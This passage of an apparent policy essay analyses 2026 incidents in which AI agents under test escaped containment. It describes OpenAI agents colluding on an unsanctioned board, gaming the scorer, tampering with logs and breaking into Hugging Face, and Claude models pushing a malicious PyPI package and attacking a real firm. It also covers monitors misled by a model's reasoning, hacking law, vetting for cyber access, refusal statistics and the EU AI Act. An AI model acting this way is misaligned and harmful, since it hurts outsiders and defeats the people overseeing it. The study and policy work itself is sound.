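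The recombinant DNA rules of 1976 handled a similar problem better by requiring more secure laboratories for hardier bacteria. A model's safeguards serve a similar purpose to weakening the bacteria. Testers often have to remove those safeguards to find out what the model can do, which is a good reason to set stricter network limits. AISI had instead loosened the safeguards and the network limits at the same time. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

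### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

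Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, a short time to investigate an incident on this scale.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with the logs. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity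 failures* (2026).

OpenAI's agents accessed five Hugging Face customer datasets. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

The victim therefore noticed before the tester did. The same thing nearly happened in the British case, where a stranger's suspicion and a maintainer's refusal blocked the attack. Outsiders were doing part of the monitoring without having agreed to it.

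### Four incidents with Claude

Anthropic (2026) has disclosed four incidents separate from AISI's, all in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and their instructions did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | Effect on outsiders |
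|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for most Python software | 15 systems installed it, and the model used login details from one to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Unauthorised access |
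| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access |

The exercises had a sensible purpose. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the partner company Irregular, describes one that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get sensitive data from a medium-sized company's database. Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name. This seems to be the exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and checking the name might have prevented the attack.

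Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and said Claude had apparently believed the real internet was a simulation. In September it said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements about them. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning.

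To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and changed the evidence it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model talked more about possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

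A rule-maker could attribute these incidents to the test method or to the models. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the models' behaviour was a problem in its own right, and the company's checks before release had not indicated anything so severe.

The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The one with Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access, and found no others as serious. A laboratory can therefore go months without knowing that it has broken a containment rule.

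### What the pauses cost

AISI stopped the related tests on 28 July and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In October, AISI reported that it had made the three changes it had said in August it would make first. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the network controls are more precise. New monitoring tracks each run in real time and can flag or block an agent. Test designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and must check that the intended solution works. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency.

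Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its internal ones. The company announced that day that outside testing had resumed, and published its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. This is reasonable, but it may exclude small research groups that cannot afford the security.

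OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring.

Nine weeks is a long pause for a body that is supposed to find dangers before models reach the public, but AISI could still do some work safely during it. On 28 September it published tests showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The pause was also better designed than the American ones in biology. AISI said from the start which changes would end the pause, and lifted most of it once it had made them, whereas the US suspension of gain-of-function projects ran far past its deadline.

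Restricting internet access also makes tests less realistic, which is harder to measure. A criminal's agent can download any tool and look up any system. If a test agent cannot, its score may be too low, and somebody may release a model that is more dangerous than the test suggested. The loss is probably small for most hacking challenges, because AISI had opened the connection mainly so that agents could download tools, and it can supply many of those itself. It already used precise network controls in its other evaluations.

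The loss is greater for attacks that depend on tricking people. A contained test needs simulated employees and maintainers. In the Google DeepMind study of manipulation, a model used more manipulative tactics on simulated people than on real ones.

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the attacks as contained tests. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But in a replica of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This makes it hard to tell what they would do on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in their tests because of improved training or because they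 recognised the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's output describes the situation as unreal. This seems right, since Mythos 5 produced similar output while attacking real people. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, because a model may behave well only because it detects a possible test.

Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. But another set of monitors, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's arguments led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

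In November, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) turned some of these lessons into general advice for tests in which agents have network access or reduced safeguards. It advises testers to limit an agent's permissions, give it login details that expire quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. All of this advice concerns how tests are run, and a team can follow it without giving up the evaluation.

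### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on two laws that were not written for AI. One prohibits unfair business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights a community shares.

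The complaint's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their safeguards, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Other alleged targets include a foreign government's health database. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

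OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other laboratories did have similar incidents, but if every laboratory has the problem, it is easier to foresee, which weakens this defense.

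The suit is based on the outcome of the testing, so a defensive purpose is a weak defense. The most helpful evidence for a company would be that it had isolated the test, monitored it and acted on warnings. The complaint mentions the removal of safeguards, which is a normal part of elicitation. If a court treated that alone as reckless, much of the testing in this field would become legally risky. The complaint is easier to defend as an objection to the combination of removed safeguards, weak isolation and no monitoring.

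Judging companies by what they could foresee might also lead them to warn the public less, because the state uses OpenAI's years of public warnings about AI cyberattacks to support its case. The state would presumably answer that it is also suing over misleading statements. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that says less about its incidents therefore takes a different legal risk.

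It will be easier to argue that the next tester who gives an unguarded agent open internet access should have foreseen that it might deceive people. Before July 2026, someone could still say in good faith that no agent had ever invented people to deceive a software maintainer.

### Were the tests too dangerous to run?

On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They demanded that it stop the testing that had led to the break-in and left it to the company to make the case for resuming, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a non-profit law group also sued OpenAI before California did.

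Their best argument is that the maintainer on GitHub and the customers of Hugging Face bore the risk of the experiments but had no say in them and no chance to prepare. California objects in its complaint that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe tests. The danger will also grow if testers change nothing. A more capable agent might have written malicious code that the maintainer could not recognise.

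AISI takes the other view, describing the behaviour as "precisely the kind" that it exists to uncover. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get. The White House also supported testing after the summer's incidents. In early August it finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking powers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

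The incidents taught people something important by accident. AISI had set out to compare two practice networks, and Irregular to measure whether a model could help a dishonest employee. Both were testing skill, but the incidents showed how models behave when a task is hard and they can reach outsiders.

Researchers have since produced much of the same behaviour in simulations, without involving any strangers. This is good evidence that they could have found it safely if they had thought to look. The real incidents proved that models would do this to real people, which simulations could not prove. As with the bird flu experiments, a second demonstration would add much less than the first, so there is little reason to accept the same risk again.

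That is a much stronger argument for closing the network than for leaving the safeguards on. A test with the safeguards on mostly measures the safeguards, so it would show little about what the model could do if a thief stole its weights and removed the safeguards, or if it were running as an agent inside a laboratory where researchers had switched them off.

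## Good-faith hacking research in law and in company access rules

Human security researchers also break into computers, so that the owners can fix the flaws before criminals find them, and they can go to prison for it. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids access without authorisation, so a researcher who gets into a hospital's records to warn the hospital breaks the law, as a thief would. Prosecutors and legislators have tried to protect such researchers by considering the purpose of a break-in. AI companies now face the same problem, because a defender and a criminal may ask a model for help in the same words.

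### Good faith in American law

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and do so in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

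Only the first of these conditions is about purpose. The other two concern conduct that prosecutors can check, such as whether the researcher copied one patient record to prove the flaw or copied all of them, and whether they then warned the hospital or demanded a ransom. The policy's example of what is not good faith, reprinted by Legal News (2022), is finding flaws in order to extort money from the owners, even if the person calls it research.

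The policy binds federal prosecutors, who must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act. It does not stop a company from suing, and JD Supra warns that researchers cannot treat it as a firm assurance. A later attorney general could also withdraw it.

The definition comes from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, so someone who bypasses the lock on their own car's software to look for flaws may break the law. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, and one has covered good-faith security research since 2015. It applies to devices that the researcher acquired lawfully, or to systems whose owner or operator has agreed. The work must take place in an "environment" designed to avoid harm, which is close to a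 containment rule. For example, a researcher could test the car's brakes in an empty yard but not on a motorway.

In 2024 campaigners asked for a similar exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including tests for biased or sexually explicit output. Shira Perlmutter, who advises the Librarian as Register of Copyrights, recommended against it, although NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Copyright Office has to consult, had supported the research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that the subject was important but found that the testers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. For example, a copyright exemption would not restore a tester's account after an AI company had closed it. An official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on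 the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, one of the campaigners that welcomed the ruling, called it a partial win because it confirmed that common ways of testing AI models do not violate section 1201. But the ruling did not protect testers from the companies, which were their main problem.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round, for the 2027 exemptions, in June, published its proposed rules on 28 October and is now taking comments. A new request from AI testers would have to answer Perlmutter's objection, and the companies' terms of service are still outside copyright law, as they were in 2024.

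### Laws on hacking tools

A law can also restrict the programs that hackers use. Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to make or supply a program intending it to be used for a hacking offence. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The second rule worries honest programmers more, since anyone who gives away a popular password cracker knows that some of its users will be criminals. Guidance for British prosecutors therefore tells them to consider whether the developer made the program solely for crime, how it reached its users, and how many people use it legitimately.

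Section 202c of the German criminal code, in force since 2007, covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Because a program has no purpose of its own, German security firms feared that the section would outlaw tools they used every day to test their customers' systems. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted it narrowly. A program suitable for committing these crimes is illegal only if somebody developed or altered it with criminal intent, and that intent must be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or advertising.

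German and British law could treat the same AI model differently. Suppose a safety team trains a model to hack better, measures the result and publishes the weights so others can check its work. Under the German court's reading, the team would probably be safe because it built the model for measurement. In Britain, a prosecutor could ask whether the team believed someone was likely to use the weights for a crime, and the team might have to admit that it did.

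### The British reform

The British Act's basic offence, unauthorised access, applies "irrespective of intent or motive", as the security company NCC Group complains. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards.

The Record's May 2026 article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes those safeguards, citing people briefed on the plan. The defence would apply only to the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they noticed a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real, even though system owners usually want proof before they act. The defence would cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people or 0.4% of the profession. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and nobody had worked out whether a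 test by an AI agent would count.

The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. That fear is reasonable if the law requires only good intentions, but the industry replies that five countries with less restrictive rules, including the United States and France, have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. The government's alternative depends almost entirely on who the researcher is. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act".

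Germany's justice ministry drafted a simpler defence in November 2024. Access would have been lawful if the researcher meant to find a flaw and report it to the manufacturer, the federal cyber security office or someone responsible for the system, and needed the access to do so. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, before the draft could reach parliament.

The British reform had not become law by the summer of 2026 either. In July the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that has lobbied for the reform for years, still expected it to be part of a forthcoming National Security Bill (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*).

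Industry bodies told The Record that the present law leads some British firms to send sensitive research through countries with clearer rules. One researcher had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later raised this with a senior police officer, who said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well be right, but a company cannot buy insurance based on that assurance or order its staff to take the risk. The American charging policy has the same weakness, since it also depends on a prosecutor's discretion. The evidence that British law deters research is consistent, but it comes mostly from people who want the law changed.

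### Export controls that caught the defenders

Export controls are the clearest case of a rule that officials aimed at attackers and had to narrow for defenders. In December 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering or operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

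A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how an attack would work. Because "technology" includes knowledge, sending that explanation abroad could count as an export. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, many security companies objected. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

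The United States reopened negotiations with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The American rule of 2021, which came eight years after the first agreement, was workable and added a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation. The 2017 exemption protects defenders by describing activities that an official can recognise, such as reporting a flaw to whoever has to fix it, so nobody has to prove a benevolent motive.

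On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating an attack on one of them. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everybody, including the vetted partners.

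The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had found that older and weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

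### How companies vet defenders

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to repair the code or attack someone who runs it. OpenAI acknowledges that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It has since relaxed one restriction by letting every user of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, though its filters still block some other harmless requests.

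Both companies now let vetted users bypass some of these blocks. Anthropic initially limited access to its Mythos Preview model, which only about 40 organisations had in April 2026, while OpenAI was opening its tools to a wider range of verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

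| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Red Team | Authorised break-ins, building attack tools | Organisations only | Proof of professional standing, such as certificates or past test reports |
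| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier blocks |

An established testing company can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with a single recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. An in-house attack team at a company or government has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. In every tier, it bans extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent". The ban on stated intent will mainly catch criminals who disclose their purpose.

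OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks and research into new flaws. By late November, users needed Red access to get fewer refusals from the newest models, and separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for this work. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what they intend to do, the risks, and how much they could strengthen cyber security generally. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

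In May, OpenAI published an illustration of how its models' responses depend on vetting. A user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses, but the version for vetted defenders writes it. When the user then asks to try the attack on a live website, that version also refuses. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds the tool and tries it on a local test system. The sample request includes a web address but no information about who owns the site. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that OpenAI vets customers once and then largely trusts them to have permission for each target.

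### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier at either company, however good they are, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. This is a real loss, because hobbyists and freelance "bug bounty" hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, find many of those flaws. The companies could answer that an individual has no employer to run background checks or notice strange behaviour. Anthropic requires background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic from Red Team applicants.

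Academic safety researchers also fit awkwardly into Anthropic's access rules. Universities can apply, but Anthropic describes four kinds of Red Team applicant: a company's own attack team, a testing firm, a smaller testing firm and a government team. A university group that wants to measure how well a model attacks a practice network is not really any of these.

In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support worker told an applicant that the company could not say why the identity check had failed and allowed no retries or appeals. One complaint does not show how often this happens. Anthropic, by contrast, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

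*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how often AI models refuse legitimate work. It uses 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack. They refused none of the requests to read through activity logs.

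The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. Perhaps students mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous. To check, the team removed the mention and tried again, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time, but it suggests that the claim of permission itself made refusal more likely.

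The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But a model in a chat still cannot check a user's claim to have permission, and criminals make the same claim. It would be sensible for the model to ignore the claim, but not to count it against the user, because that punishes honest people for explaining themselves.

Campbell and colleagues want models to infer intent from the longer conversation. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging each request by its technical content and likely outcome rather than its stated intent. They consider how much the request would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need such help. This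 seems the better approach for anonymous users, since a patient criminal can fake a whole conversation. But it cannot help professionals whose legitimate job is to build dangerous attacks, so they need some form of vetting.

### Safe harbours for people who test AI

The access programmes mainly serve people who use AI to test other software. A company's terms may forbid people from testing the AI model itself, and the company can close the accounts of those who try. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who keep to agreed conditions. Longpre also took part in the Copyright Office's hearing on the AI exemption the following month.

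Under the legal half of the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical half, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or non-profit groups vouch for researchers in advance, or have an independent reviewer hear appeals against suspensions.

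Protecting researchers from losing their accounts is probably more valuable than protecting them from lawsuits, since they are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued. It is also harder to grant, because a company can decide about a lawsuit months later with all the facts, but it has to decide about a suspicious account while the account is still active. It would help if a university vouched for the project, though the university would see only the research plan and not what the researcher typed.

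Companies already accept some good-faith hacking research when they invite people to attack their models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a scheme for reporting ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Such invitations cover the flaws the company wants to hear about, but a researcher who suspects that a model manipulates its users or favours its maker's products may need protection for a test the company never asked for.

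### What passes for proof of purpose

In May, OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access would depend on who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Purpose is not among these criteria, though applicants must describe their intended use. OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

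Authorisation is the most useful substitute for knowing a researcher's purpose, because it comes from someone else and exists before the work starts. It is still evidence about method rather than purpose, since a corrupt tester may have a valid contract and a public-spirited researcher may have no permission. The Justice Department's policy protects public-spirited researchers who lack permission, so it relies on the care they take and what they do with their findings. A company deciding whether to unlock a model needs evidence before the work begins, when neither of those can be observed.

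Care matters even when nobody doubts the purpose. The testers whose agents attacked strangers in 2026 were trying to make AI safer, but a test with an open network connection and no live monitoring is hard to describe as designed to avoid harm.

Authorisation proves less in evaluations of AI models than in ordinary security work. A tester who builds a practice network owns it and needs nobody's permission to attack it, but a criminal can build one too. The owner's permission therefore cannot distinguish a safety laboratory from a gang training its tools, as it would if they were testing a hospital's network, so a company has to look at what the customer does over time. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. It exempts some organisations, and nobody monitors a customer who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

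## The EU AI Act's research exemption and duties to test models

AI companies decide which outsiders may use their models for hacking research, but European Union law also affects safety testing. The AI Act bans AI systems that harmfully manipulate or deceive people, exempts much of the research on such systems, and requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious dangers. In Britain, laws against child abuse images made it risky for companies to check whether their own models could produce such images.

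### The ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has banned marketing, putting into service or using certain AI systems in the EU that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

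This is both a purpose test ("objective") and an outcome test ("effect"), and meeting either is enough. A sales assistant designed to frighten pensioners into buying worthless insurance has the objective, even if most of them refuse. A game whose characters lie to entertain players may not have that objective, but it could have the effect if the lies lead players to spend their rent money.

A scientist who builds a system to distort people's decisions has built a system with that objective, even if the scientist's ultimate aim is to learn how to protect people. The word "seeks" in the American pathogen policy likewise applies regardless of the ultimate aim.

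But significant harm is also a condition of the ban, and that condition probably protects more laboratory studies than any exemption does. A study like Google DeepMind's, which used invented investment funds, would be unlikely to break the ban even if the Act had no exemption for research.

### Two exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes an AI system or model from the Act if its developers built it, and put it into service, for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion is a purpose test, and the word "sole" makes it strict.

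Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. This pre-release exclusion depends on timing, so a company working on an unreleased product qualifies even if its only aim is profit.

The European Commission explains both in paragraphs 30 to 33 of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators are likely to use them as a starting point.

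According to the Commission, developers may experiment before release with techniques that would look manipulative in a consumer product. Scientists may also study how people respond to "AI-driven subliminal or deceptive stimuli", because the results can make later systems safer. The Commission treats this as research under Article 2(6), so the ban does not apply.

Paragraph 32 sets two limits on the pre-release exclusion. A company that turns its research into a product must obey the Act once it releases the product. The exclusion, in Article 2(8), also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city wants to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival and recruits volunteers for the system to identify. Even though the volunteers have agreed, the city must either follow the Act's rules for such systems or use one of the Act's special procedures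 for supervised trials.

Finally, the Commission expects all research to meet recognised ethical and professional standards and to comply with other EU law, such as data protection.

### Would a covert experiment on a forum be exempt?

The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit was still running when the ban took effect. Switzerland is not in the EU, but the Act can apply to users of AI in other countries if people in the EU use the output.

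Suppose researchers at a university in Vienna try something similar. They write software that sends posts from a public health forum to a commercial language model and publishes the model's replies under invented names, and they tell nobody. Some replies contain arguments for stopping a prescribed medicine, and some readers stop taking it.

The ban would probably apply without the exclusions. The software is designed to deceive readers and change their decisions, and giving up a medicine can cause significant harm. If the replies had been about daylight saving time instead, they would not have met the harm condition, and the researchers would not have needed an exemption.

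The pre-release exclusion would help the researchers little. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and the university is already using its software on real people. If the researchers called the project a test, it would be a test outside the laboratory, and the exclusion does not cover real-world testing. They could reply that the Act defines real-world testing narrowly, as a trial that checks a system against the Act's requirements, but they would still have to explain why a system in daily use was not in service.

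The research exclusion fits better, because the team wrote the software only for the study, but that software contains a commercial model. Recital 25, part of the Act's introductory statement of reasons, provides that AI systems not developed solely for research remain subject to the Act even when used in research (text from the AI Act Explorer). A strict regulator could point out that the company behind the model did not develop it for science. The university could answer that the Act distinguishes a model from a system, and that its system also includes the instructions, the invented identities and the posting tool.

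I think most readers of the text would agree that the university has the better argument, since few universities train their own large models and the exclusion would otherwise help almost none of them. But if the researchers had simply typed the posts into an ordinary chatbot and pasted its answers into the forum, the ban would apply, because they would not have developed a system. That is an odd result, since the people on the forum would be just as badly off.

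Consent makes no difference to the research exclusion either. The Commission demands that research meet ethical standards "including when excluded from the scope of the AI Act", which implies that research that breaches those standards can still be excluded. The Vienna experiment would therefore probably be exempt from the ban on manipulation. It could still break data protection law, for example if the software guessed people's illnesses from their old posts. The university's ethics committee could also object.

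So the Act might exempt a secret experiment on patients but not a street trial with willing volunteers. This distinction makes some sense because the Act regulates products, and the city in the Commission's example is preparing to use one. But anyone who wants to protect the subjects of persuasion experiments has to rely on other rules.

### Research with more than one purpose

Much safety research is also product development. For example, OpenAI's retrained version of gpt-oss served both purposes. Whether the "sole purpose" of such a model is scientific research depends on how one reads the Act.

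On a narrow reading, a commercial motive is enough to lose the research exclusion. The Act's national security exclusion supports this reading. It covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or security purposes, and the Commission explains that a system marketed for both security and civilian purposes falls under the Act. The word "sole" in the research exclusion means much the same as "exclusively". Recital 25 also has a separate exemption for "product-oriented research", which lasts only until release. That exemption would be unnecessary if product research already counted as science.

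On a broad reading, the exemption depends on the purpose of each system, not the purpose of the company. OpenAI made its retrained model only to measure something and never sold it. The company used the knowledge commercially, but universities also license their discoveries, and their laboratory equipment is still considered scientific.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but the broad one would be better for safety research, particularly when a company builds a model organism to study deception and never intends to sell it. The disagreement has little effect before release, because the pre-release exclusion also covers commercial work. The table shows where it starts to matter.

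| Activity | Research exclusion, Article 2(6) | Pre-release exclusion, Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| A university builds a deceptive chatbot for a laboratory experiment | Yes | Yes, until it puts the chatbot into service |
| A company tests an unreleased model for manipulation in the laboratory | Doubtful, as it is also developing a product | Yes |
| The company repeats the test on a model it already sells | Doubtful | No |
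| A university secretly tries purpose-built software on a forum | Probably | Probably not |
| A city tries out a system on volunteers in the street | No, as the city wants to use the system | No |

The situation in the third row is common because developers and outside testers keep evaluating models after release. They can still avoid the ban by designing tests that do no significant harm, which is safer than relying on an exemption.

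### Models that companies use before release

AI companies often let their own staff use a model for months before customers can. It is unclear whether this counts as putting the model into service, which would end the pre-release exclusion.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that an organisation can put an AI system into service by using it internally. They interpret "putting into service" as including "in-house development and deployment", and give the example of a public authority that builds a system to predict benefit fraud and then uses it itself. By analogy, a company whose engineers use an unreleased model to write its software has gone beyond developing the model.

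A company could object that the definition refers to a system's "intended purpose", and the purpose of a prototype may be to find out what it is good for. It could also argue that staff who use a model every day discover faults, so their work is partly testing. The definition also requires use in the EU, so a company that keeps the model in California could argue that it has not put anything into service in the EU.

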